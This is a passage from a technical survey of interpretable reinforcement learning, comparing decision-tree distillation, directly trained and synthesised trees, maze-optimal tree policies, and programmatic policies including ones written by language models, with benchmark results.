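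"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves an upper bound on the loss that grows in proportion to the episode's length, as long as the policy is accurate in critical states. The corresponding bound for DAgger can grow with the square of the length. However, the proof assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

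In Pong, the teacher was a DQN that played from images and always won 21–0. The tree received the ball's position and velocity and the motion of the agent's paddle. The table gives the number of nodes, counting both tests and leaves, in the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests, far too many for a person to follow. Accepting a score one point lower reduces this to 63 tests, which a patient reader could follow. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

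Later experiments did not find the same benefit from the weights. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of equal size played Atari Pong about equally well with and without them. In Cart-Pole with episodes of up to 500 steps, Marton and colleagues' trees of depth 5 averaged 457 with VIPER and 446 with unweighted distillation, and their trees of depth 8 averaged 480 and 476. Both groups used PPO teachers in these tests, so the weights came from action probabilities. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the weights may help only when the teacher estimates returns well, as a good DQN does.

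### Proving what a tree will do

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could verify. An axis-aligned tree divides the possible states into boxes and takes the same action in every state within a box, so a solver for linear inequalities can check a claim about infinitely many states at once.

A policy is robust at a given state if its action stays the same when no input changes by more than some amount ε. For the 769-node Pong tree, computing the largest such ε took under 3 seconds per state. On a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five test states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

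Proving that an agent never loses requires a model of the game's physics, which Bastani and colleagues did not have for Atari Pong, so they built a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. A 31-node tree played it perfectly in tests, but a solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. They added one test at the root of the tree that chooses a safer action in such positions, and the solver then proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. The proof assumes that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed.

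The original network did not lose from that position, so distillation seems to have introduced the error. The researchers could not rule out that the network loses from other positions.

For Cart-Pole, a tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps. The solver proved that the pole stays up from any starting state in a small range, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

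### Trees as editable programs

INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, distils a network into an oblique tree, which does not need dozens of thresholds to compare the heights of ball and paddle. It gives CART the difference between every pair of numbers in the state as extra features, so a single test can be

ball.y − player.y ≤ 4

The state contains positions from successive frames, so the differences between pairs of features also give velocities. Seaquest has 172 state features and therefore 14,706 differences, too many for the available memory. Removing features that never change left 54 features and 1,431 differences.

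With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games, but not in Tennis. Kohler and colleagues report that axis-aligned trees fell far short of the teachers. VIPER's tree that played Pong perfectly was axis-aligned, but it had 769 nodes and received velocities directly as input.

INTERPRETER then turns the tree into a Python program of nested if-else statements, which people can edit. In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that can pick up divers, but the game gives no points for saving them. Neither the network nor the tree brought the divers to the surface. Adding a line at the start of the program to make the submarine go up when it has a diver raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height. Replacing it with the ball's height left the score unchanged and kept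 the agent from failing when the opponent stood still. For Tennis, Kohler and colleagues extracted a separate 32-node tree for each side of the net, and the pair played better than one 64-node tree.

Kohler and colleagues argue that differences remain easy to understand because they represent things like distances. That is true of two positions on a screen, but less so in their farming example, where INTERPRETER reproduced an expert's fertiliser schedule exactly, using tests such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −39.5. The program is short, but it's hard to say what that difference means.

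### Pruning a large tree

Another way to get a small tree is to prune a large one. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used the method of Kohler and colleagues to distill networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then compared three ways to shrink the trees. One limits the tree's depth. Another replaces a branch with a leaf when nearly all its training examples have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and tries removing the least-visited ones.

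Rarely visited nodes may matter most, for the reason VIPER's weights illustrate. The method based on visits therefore measures the reward after each batch of removals. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing each half of the batch separately, until it isolates the nodes the policy needs. This method did best in most environments. In Cart-Pole, it cut the tree to six leaves without reducing performance.

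In LunarLander, the agent must land a small spacecraft. On a version with continuous engine power, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced the average reward from 237 to 206, but at 116 leaves the average was 138. Scores varied by roughly 90 to 165 points around these averages, so the difference between the two smaller trees may partly be due to chance.

Pruning can't recover performance lost in distillation. On half-cheetah, even the unpruned tree scored 5,023, against its teacher's 8,898, and on a two-legged walking robot it scored 1,815 against 3,917. Kohler and colleagues had reported matching their half-cheetah teacher with much smaller trees, so results for this task are inconsistent.

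### Linear students

A student model can also be a regression instead of a tree. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) recorded 1,000 episodes from each trained network and used plain behaviour cloning to fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression. It also calculated how much each feature contributed to the network's choices, but did not use these values to train the students.

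The linear regression predicts the action's number as if it were a quantity. In one Ms. Pac-Man state it predicts 6.76, which rounds to action 7. If the teacher picks action 2 or action 8 about equally often in similar states, the prediction will be near 5, which may be an unrelated move. Logistic regression avoids this problem by computing a separate score for each action and picking the highest.

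The table shows each student's return as a percentage of its teacher's:

| Game | Teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

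The LunarLander results with a DQN teacher support the idea behind VIPER, that agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to performance when some mistakes reduce the return far more than others. The tree matched the teacher's action in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, yet the logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's.

The Atari students are not very readable because their inputs are 16 unnamed outputs of a neural network. A typical test is "feature 13 ≤ 0.81". Qian and colleagues leave assigning meanings to these features for future work. In LunarLander, the inputs are physical quantities such as velocity and angle, so people can read the students' formulas directly.

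### Soft trees and the cost of hardening them

Soft trees can learn by gradient descent because they have no sharp tests. Each node computes a probability for each branch, typically from a weighted sum of all the features, and the output blends the actions of all the leaves according to the probability of reaching them. For example, the root of a soft Cart-Pole tree that Marton and colleagues trained computes

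σ(0.99 − 1.14 · cart position − 0.30 · cart velocity + 0.94 · pole angle + 0.11 · tip velocity)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is much harder to read than a threshold test, and a reader would have to follow every path at once.

Silva and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train a soft tree as the policy and then harden it into an ordinary tree with one feature per test. However, the soft tree may depend on blending its leaves' outputs, which hardening removes. For example, if three successive tests each favour one branch by 55% to 45%, the leaf at the end of that path contributes only 0.55³, or about 17%, of the soft tree's output, but after hardening it alone decides the action. In experiments by Marton and colleagues, hardening lowered the average Cart-Pole score from 500 to 128.

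### Training a hard tree by gradient descent

SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, never needs this conversion because the policy is an ordinary hard tree throughout training. It starts with a complete tree of depth 7, which has 127 tests and 128 leaves. Each test stores a score and a threshold for every feature. To choose an action, SYMPOL uses only the feature with the highest score and rounds the result of the comparison:

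test = round(σ(feature − threshold))

If the feature is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, σ(−0.2) is 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the state takes the branch for values below the threshold. Rounding has a gradient of zero, so SYMPOL ignores the rounding step when it computes the update. It uses the gradient of σ, which is about 0.25 here, to determine which direction to move the threshold. Researchers call this a straight-through operator. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but the tree that chooses actions is always a hard one.

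SYMPOL deals with the instability of trees in several ways. As training proceeds, it collects more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount, and averages its gradients over larger batches. It also keeps the scores for features small, which makes it easier for a test to switch to another feature. The critic remains a neural network, as in NUDGE. Performance fell when Marton and colleagues removed any one of these components.

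They compared SYMPOL with networks, soft trees, and trees distilled by a simplified form of VIPER without weights. Each method trained for a million steps in each of five runs. Higher scores are better, including among negative ones. The last column gives the average number of nodes:

| Policy | Cart-Pole | Acrobot | LunarLander | Mountain Car | Pendulum | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 50.5 |
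| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 | – |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 | – |

SYMPOL clearly did best among the hard trees in LunarLander and Pendulum, and its trees were on average smaller than the distilled ones. Training took under 30 seconds per million steps, about as long as training a neural network. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. SYMPOL's tree for this task is easy to summarise: it pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, with a force that depends mainly on the car's position.

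Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no "information loss", meaning that the tree they train is the tree that acts. The tree can still perform worse than a network, as in LunarLander, where SYMPOL scored almost 300 points less.

SYMPOL did better in grid worlds, where the features encode which object is in each square. In a grid with a strip of lava that has a single gap, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.799 for the deeper distilled tree. In two of the other grid worlds, the distilled trees did as well as SYMPOL or slightly better.

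### Finding the best small tree with a known model

With an exact model of the environment, researchers can search for the best tree of a given size without a teacher or a gradient. The model must list a finite set of states and give the probability of each next state after every action. However, *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the best tree of a given shape is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

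OMDT, which Vos and Verwer published in 2023, turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It uses x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Finding the best policy of any kind means choosing x to

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward, subject to a balance condition for each state:

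visits to s = probability of starting in s + γ · expected arrivals from other states

OMDT adds yes-or-no variables for each test's feature and threshold and for each leaf's action, and requires every state to take the action of the leaf it reaches. A general-purpose solver then looks for the best combination. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was feasible for about 1,000 to 10,000 states and tree depths of up to about 5 to 7. For tic-tac-toe, OMDT needed hours to overtake VIPER.

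SPOT breaks the large program into smaller ones. It calculates the value of every state under the current tree, holds these values fixed, and searches for the tree whose actions look best for one step. Then it recalculates the values and repeats. With the values fixed, a state's contribution no longer depends on what the tree does in other states, so SPOT can quickly compute an upper limit for a whole family of trees by choosing the best tree in the family separately for each state. If the limit is below the best result so far, SPOT discards the family.

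Xiong and colleagues gave OMDT and SPOT an hour each to find trees of depth 3. In the last column, OMDT ran for five minutes to provide a starting tree for SPOT. The scores are normalised returns:

| Model | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT with starting tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administration 1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| System administration 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
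| Network protocol (csma) 1 | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| Wireless network 1 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network 2 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Network protocol (csma) 2 | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 |

SPOT with a starting tree did better than OMDT on five of nine models and worse on three, although Xiong and colleagues say it consistently beats OMDT. The only large improvement was on FireWire, and the reported gain of 506% on the first csma model is a difference between two values close to zero. SPOT is guaranteed to find the optimum only if some tree of the allowed size is an optimal policy for the environment, which may well be false at depth 3.

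Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool dtPaynt instead considers a large set of trees at once. It computes the best policy that can be built by choosing, in each state, an action from any tree in the set. There may be no single tree that produces this policy, but no tree in the set can do better. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the set. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether one tree can represent the policy. If none can, the solver identifies a small group of conflicting decisions, which dtPaynt uses to split the set in two.

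With 20 minutes for each of 21 models at eight depths, dtPaynt and OMDT did about equally well on the smaller models. On the larger ones, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT did not beat dtPaynt at any depth. On one csma model, dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum, while OMDT barely improved on a tree with no tests. Both tools usually ran out of time before proving that their trees were the best possible.

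dtPaynt also worked on models with about a million states, but size alone says little about difficulty. For one model with a million states, it found an optimal tree with no tests at all in 547 seconds. The tree always names the same action, and where that action is unavailable the agent picks at random. A harder case was a Pac-Man model with 853,000 states, for which a tree with six tests achieved 76% of the possible improvement over random play in about 23 minutes.

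For models that need a deep tree, dtPaynt can shrink a tree built by another program, replacing one branch at a time. On a csma model with 1.5 million states, it cut the tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour and lost less than 1% of the performance.

### What copying and direct training lose

A distilled tree may use its few tests on decisions that hardly affect the return, or copy a strategy that a small tree cannot carry out. For example, Akrour and colleagues suggest that a simple policy might have to crawl where a network would run. In a small maze that Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, but the best tree of depth 2 takes only 13.3. They also found models with an optimal tree of depth 2 where the optimal policy from a standard solver did not fit into a tree of depth 5. A tree distilled from the solver's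 policy would have to be larger without achieving a higher return.

Direct training avoids this problem but makes learning harder. In LunarLander, SYMPOL's trees averaged 55 nodes and scored −57, while Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree, with 32 leaves and 63 nodes, scored 206. The comparison is rough, because their version of the game had continuous actions and their teacher used a different algorithm. Still, it suggests that a tree of about this size can land the spacecraft fairly well, and that SYMPOL's gradient training failed to find one. Distilling a large tree and then pruning it by its actual return may therefore work better than distilling a small tree or training one directly, at least where a strong teacher exists.

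## Programs and short policies for structured environments

A policy can be much shorter than even a well-pruned tree when its environment repeats itself. Suppose a robot on a grid stands at the foot of a staircase, facing right. A list of its actions for a staircase of 50 steps has 200 entries, but a loop needs one line:

while not at the top: turn left, move, turn right, move

The same line works for a staircase of any height because the loop repeats as long as the robot finds that it is not at the top.

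A loop also gives the agent a simple memory. If the robot sees only the squares next to it, two moments on the staircase can look the same but need different actions. The program can choose the right action each time because it is at a different point in the loop. An ordinary decision tree that receives only the current observation would choose the same action both times.

### An optimal policy for mazes made of boxes

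*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a small decision tree can be an optimal policy for one class of mazes. The agent moves on an infinite grid with d whole-number coordinates, changing one coordinate by 1 at each step (up, down, left or right in two dimensions). The maze has k obstacles, which are rectangles (or boxes, in higher dimensions) with sides parallel to the axes. The agent can walk along an obstacle's edge, but a move into its interior leaves the agent where it was. Each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal, so an optimal policy follows a shortest path from every starting point.

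The policy is an oblique tree, in which each test compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. For every such maze, there is an optimal tree with a depth of

O(log k + 2^d)

The O means the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. In two or three dimensions, squaring the number of obstacles only about doubles the depth. If the starting point has at most n nonzero coordinates, 2^n replaces 2^d. The count in the proof is actually d log k + 2^d, which grows at the same rate when d is fixed.

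The proof starts by drawing lines across the whole maze, through every side of every obstacle and through the goal. These lines cut the maze into cells that are either completely free or completely blocked, so all routes within a free cell between two of its points have the same length unless they double back.

This lets us reroute any shortest path through corners, the points where the lines cross, without making it longer. We follow the path backwards from the goal to the last place where it reached a new line. The corner on that line that is level with the goal belongs to the same cell, so going through it doesn't lengthen the path. We then treat this corner as the goal and repeat the step.

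The infinite maze has now shrunk to a finite set of corners, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can compute the distance V(c) from each corner c to the goal. The tree finds the agent's cell by binary search, which accounts for the logarithm. It then compares the cell's corners, of which there are at most 2^d, and picks the one with the smallest

steps from the agent to c + V(c)

Within the cell, the agent stays on the same side of a given corner, so the number of steps is a weighted sum of its coordinates and a linear test is enough.

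Mansour and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for building the tree. The algorithm needs a complete map of the maze, so it plans rather than learning by trial and error.

### A maze with two walls

In a maze made up for illustration, the goal is at (0, 0) and y increases upwards. Two overlapping walls form an L. The upright wall spans x from 2 to 4 and y from 2 to 10, and the low wall spans x from 2 to 12 and y from 2 to 4. The agent starts at (9, 5), inside the angle of the L, with both walls between it and the goal.

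The lines are at x = 0, 2, 4 and 12 and at y = 0, 2, 4 and 10. Up to three tests per coordinate place the agent in the cell where x is between 4 and 12 and y between 4 and 10. This cell has four corners:

| Corner | Steps to corner | Steps from corner to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 10), top of the upright wall | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| (12, 4), end of the low wall | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| (4, 4), inside the angle | 6 | 20 | 26 |
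| (12, 10), open space | 8 | 22 | 30 |

The agent should go round the end of the low wall. For other points in the cell, going over the top of the upright wall is at least as good when

(x − 4) + (10 − y) + 14 ≤ (12 − x) + (y − 4) + 16

This simplifies to x − y ≤ 2. The other two corners never give a shorter path, so this one test is enough for the whole cell.

The agent does not have to go through the tree again at every step. Mansour and colleagues store each action together with a condition, and the agent repeats the action while the condition holds. From (9, 5), the policy becomes

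right while x < 12

down while y > 0

left while x > 0

These three lines produce 3 + 5 + 12 = 20 steps, as in the table. After the first search through the tree, finding each further line takes constant time, because the agent only moves from one corner to the next. The policy also stays optimal if every move has the same chance of failing and leaving the agent in place, since this lengthens all paths by the same factor on average.

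### Is the maze tree readable?

Mansour and colleagues claim in their title that mazes involve no tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that Mansour and colleagues call the policy interpretable because it is a tree, without evaluating its interpretability. They cite user studies in which people found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than models with equations, including oblique trees.

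The objection is good. The test x − y ≤ 2 is easy to understand with a map, but the threshold of 2 includes the two distances to the goal, so someone who has only the tree can apply the test without learning which routes it compares.

The theorem also limits the tree's depth but not its size. With 50 obstacles, reaching an action takes around 17 tests, but the whole tree may have to cover about 10,000 cells. The number of dimensions matters even more. Mansour and colleagues suggest that choosing drug doses for a patient in intensive care resembles navigating a maze, with unsafe doses as obstacles. With ten drugs, a cell can have 1,024 corners to compare.

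A policy tree can also be shallow without capturing any structure. If someone blocked squares at random on a 100 by 100 grid, the tree would still be shallow, but it would amount to a list of squares. The policy is short only when a few large obstacles are enough to describe the maze.

### Programs that drive a car

For most tasks no such construction exists, and researchers have to search for a short policy. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced PIRL, a framework in which the policy is a program in a small language. The program receives the history of the agent's observations. It can read a recent sensor value (an operation called peek), combine a series of values, for example by adding them up (fold), and do arithmetic.

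This language allows far too many programs to search, so a person also supplies a sketch, a grammar that restricts the form of the program. For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allows if-else statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for keeping a quantity near a target. A PID controller adds up the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change, each multiplied by a constant.

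The search looks for a program that imitates a trained neural network. In each round, it lists programs similar to the current one, tunes their constants, and keeps the program whose actions are closest to the network's on a set of recorded histories. The new program then drives a lap, and the network labels the situations the program encountered with the actions the network would take, much as in DAgger. The search ends when the return stops improving.

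One program that it found for the accelerator is

acceleration = 3.97 · (target − rpm) + 0.01 · (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 · (previous rpm − rpm)

Here rpm is the engine speed on the simulator's scale, and an error is the target minus rpm. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can see that the program uses only two of the 29 sensors and that its if-else statement probably has little effect. If the position sensor runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, the condition holds on only a thousandth of the track's width.

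The lap times below fit this reading, at least for the easier track, Speedway:

| Policy | Speedway | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without if-else | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without the network's help | 2:07 | none in 12 hours |

Without a sketch, or without the labelled situations from the program's own driving, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The best programs were 13% slower than the network on Speedway and 45% slower on Aalborg.

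The programs finished on all four new tracks, while the networks crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also steered more smoothly and tolerated faults. When the two sensors the programs depend on failed half of the time, the Speedway program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove only 21.

### Searching a learned space of programs

Karel, a teaching language from 1981, has open-ended loops, which PIRL's language lacks. Karel programs control a robot that moves through a grid with walls and markers. The robot has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put one down) and five perceptions, such as whether the square in front is clear. Programs combine these with if, if-else, while and repeat.

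A small change to such a program can alter its behaviour completely, which makes search difficult. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by first learning a smoother space to search. Its method, LEAPS, generates 50,000 random programs and trains a variational autoencoder to compress each program into a vector and rebuild it. Two further loss terms compare what the programs do and push those that behave identically, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move", towards similar vectors.

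For a new task, LEAPS samples vectors from a learned space, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and shifts its sampling towards the vectors whose programs earned the most reward. It needs no neural teacher and uses the same learned space for every Karel task.

The learned space may not be necessary. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) identifies hill climbing on the program itself as the strongest earlier method for Karel. Hill climbing replaces a random piece of the program with another valid piece and keeps the change if the return rises. It needs tens of millions of program runs.

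### Learning a program by gradient descent

Hill climbing uses only a program's total return and ignores the rest of what happened in the game. π-PRL (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) uses individual steps by training the program with policy gradients. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) describes how π-PRL works and where it can fail.

The programs are chains of if-else statements. Each condition asks whether a weighted sum of the state's features is above zero. At each point in the chain, the program can either stop with an action or continue with another if-else, and π-PRL gives each option a probability. It also softens the conditions, so that a state takes each branch to some degree. The policy is then a mixture over all the possible paths through these programs:

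π(a | s) = Σ P(path) · π_path(a | s)

Every part of this is differentiable, so training can adjust the program's structure and weights together. At the end, π-PRL extracts the most probable program and trains it further.

Extraction causes the same trouble as hardening a soft tree. If the discarded paths had a total probability of m, the return changes by

(1/(1 − γ)) · average of m · (value of kept paths − value of discarded paths)

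In a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach random goals, the return dropped sharply when Hu and colleagues extracted the program halfway through training. The second half of training did not make up for this drop.

DiPRL, their own method, adds a penalty on the entropy of the structure's probabilities, which is low when one structure has nearly all the probability. The mixture therefore shrinks towards a single program while it is still learning, and little is left to discard. For Cart-Pole, it found a program with the maximum score of 500:

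left if −0.16 − 0.31 · position − 2.1 · velocity − 6.6 · angle − 2.3 · angular velocity > 0, otherwise right

Roughly, this program pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning or falling. It has no loop and is an oblique tree with one test. π-PRL and DiPRL show how to train conditions by gradient descent, but their language cannot express repetition the way Karel's can.

### Policies that language models write as code

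Language models have made the search much more efficient because they can generate sensible programs from the start. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of Karel and the task and asked for Python programs, which they converted into Karel's language. They then started hill climbing from the best ones.

In the DoorKey task, the robot must pick up a key in one room to open a second room, then put a marker on the goal there. Earlier methods mostly got stuck at about half of the reward, even after trying a million programs. GPT-4's programs already had two stages but navigated poorly, and hill climbing found a full solution within about 500,000 programs. Asking GPT-4 to revise its own programs stopped helping after about two rounds.

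With newer models, revision alone can be enough. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a Python policy for each of six Atari games, using object lists from OCAtari. After each episode, the model saw what had happened and rewrote the program. One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The next version aimed for

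predicted height = ball's height + 5 · ball's vertical velocity

and moved the paddle if it was more than 4 pixels away from that height. The score rose from −8 to 18. In the Pong frame used earlier, the ball is at 122 and moving down by 3 pixels per frame, so the target is 137, and the paddle at 100 moves down. This is almost the three-part rule from the first section, with a prediction added.

The Pong program took seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 game steps. In all six games, the programs beat PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps. They also beat networks trained for 20 million steps in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but not in Pong, Breakout or Freeway. These scores are medians of each run's best episode, so they probably overstate how well a policy plays on average. Revision was also erratic, and 72% of episodes scored below the best program so far.

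Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, used a similar method on three games:

| Game | Python policy | DQN | PPO | Human | Lines of code, first and best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 14.6 | 49, 131 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30.5 | 95, 125 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 | 117, 146 |

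Training took 36 to 91 minutes per game, less than for the networks in the table, although a highly optimised deep agent can score about 450 in Breakout after 33 minutes of training. People contributed more here than in *Code to Control*. They divided each policy into functions, wrote advice for different score levels, and added a function for digging tunnels through the bricks in Breakout. The caveat about near-perfect object lists applies to both papers.

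*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) reports programs that perform about as well as policies trained with PPO. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), evolved programs earned less reward on average than neural policies but did better on safety-critical measures.

Outside video games, *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write complete policies for 16 one-player text games. The programs had an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 when GPT-5.2 chose every move with high reasoning. However, GPT-5.2 earned more reward in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. Running GPT-5.2 with high reasoning and a version without reasoning cost about $640 in total, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

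Code that a language model writes is not always as clear as it looks. The Flappy Bird program in *Code to Control* has three tests of the bird's vertical speed in which both outcomes lead to the same action. The tests have no effect, but a hurried reader could conclude that the bird responds to its speed there. Comments can also mislead, because they are post hoc explanations and not part of the policy. According to a comment in the Pong program, the paddle is held at the centre when there is no ball, but the code leaves it where it is.

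### Do programs generalise better than networks?

PIRL and LEAPS supported the view that programmatic policies generalize better to new situations because they are programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this view by changing how the competing neural networks were trained. Their group, which includes Levi Lelis, itself works on programmatic policies.

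In TORCS, they suspected that the programs finished new tracks by driving slowly, so they halved the weight of forward speed in the network's reward. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap, and 76% and 69% of those 13 also finished on the two new tracks. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 learned to finish, but all four also finished on both new tracks. So a network can generalise here, but training it this way is unreliable.

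In Karel, the earlier networks either saw the whole grid or had a complicated form of memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only what a Karel program can perceive, plus the agent's last action. The table shows average returns on the small training grids, followed by those on 100 by 100 grids:

| Task | LEAPS | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with Karel's perceptions and last action |
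|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simple network does at least as well as LEAPS in every case. An agent that sees only nearby squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. The last action provides the memory that a program gets from its position in a loop. Most of LEAPS's advantage over the earlier networks therefore seems to come from its limited view of the grid, much as Garrido-Merchán attributed the transfer of his logic programs to relational features.

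The third test, in which a car has to leave a parking space tighter than any in training, gave a less clear result. Policies written as state machines, which switch between a few fixed manoeuvres, succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases. DQN networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. The state machines' success rate fell less, but mainly because it was already low in training. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, which none of the 15 networks did.

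Rajabpour and colleagues argue that benchmarks should instead require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to visit. They propose a maze with few walls, where following a wall does not work. For this maze, a language model wrote a breadth-first search, which explores all squares one step away, then two steps away, and so on. The program solved both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 mazes, while a network with memory had returns of about 0.1 on either size.

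The example shows that a program can express a solution that works at every size, but the comparison with the network is unfair. Breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a textbook algorithm that was very likely in the language model's training data, whereas the network had to learn from reward alone.

### When the task lacks the assumed structure

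A policy language builds in assumptions about the task. If they are wrong, the search may find nothing useful, or the program may work only where it was trained. LEAPS's score fell from 0.45 to 0.00 in Harvester, where the robot has to collect markers from all over the grid. Karel's repeat statement runs at most 19 times, so a program that sweeps a small grid with fixed counts could easily fail on a large one.

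The Flappy Bird programs in *Code to Control* show how far a program can adapt when only its numbers change. Ahmed and colleagues tested three programs under eight changes to the game's physics. All three survived stronger gravity, air resistance or narrower gaps without modification. Where the programs failed, refitting their numbers often restored full survival. Refitting did not help when gravity pointed upwards, because the programs then needed different conditions for flapping, not just different numbers.

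A policy written as a program can still be hard to read if the task has no evident rules of thumb. For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write 14 named quantities, such as the body's tilt or the difference between front and back legs. A random search then fitted the weights that turn these quantities into motor commands. The half-cheetah has six motors, so its policy has 84 weights. It achieved a return of 3,959, close to that of VIPER's tree with 9,757 nodes. The policy is much smaller than the tree, but it is still hard to read because every motor command depends on all 14 quantities at once.

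Some tasks require looking ahead. Lou and colleagues restricted their complete policies to one-player games because playing against an opponent often requires searching through possible moves. A program can contain such a search, as the breadth-first example shows, and still be only a few lines long. Anyone can then read the whole policy and see what kind of path the agent will take, but working out a single action by hand could mean visiting thousands of squares.

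## Learning visual features and a formula policy together

A policy can also be a short formula that turns the numbers in a state directly into an action. For Mountain Car, one such formula is

force = velocity

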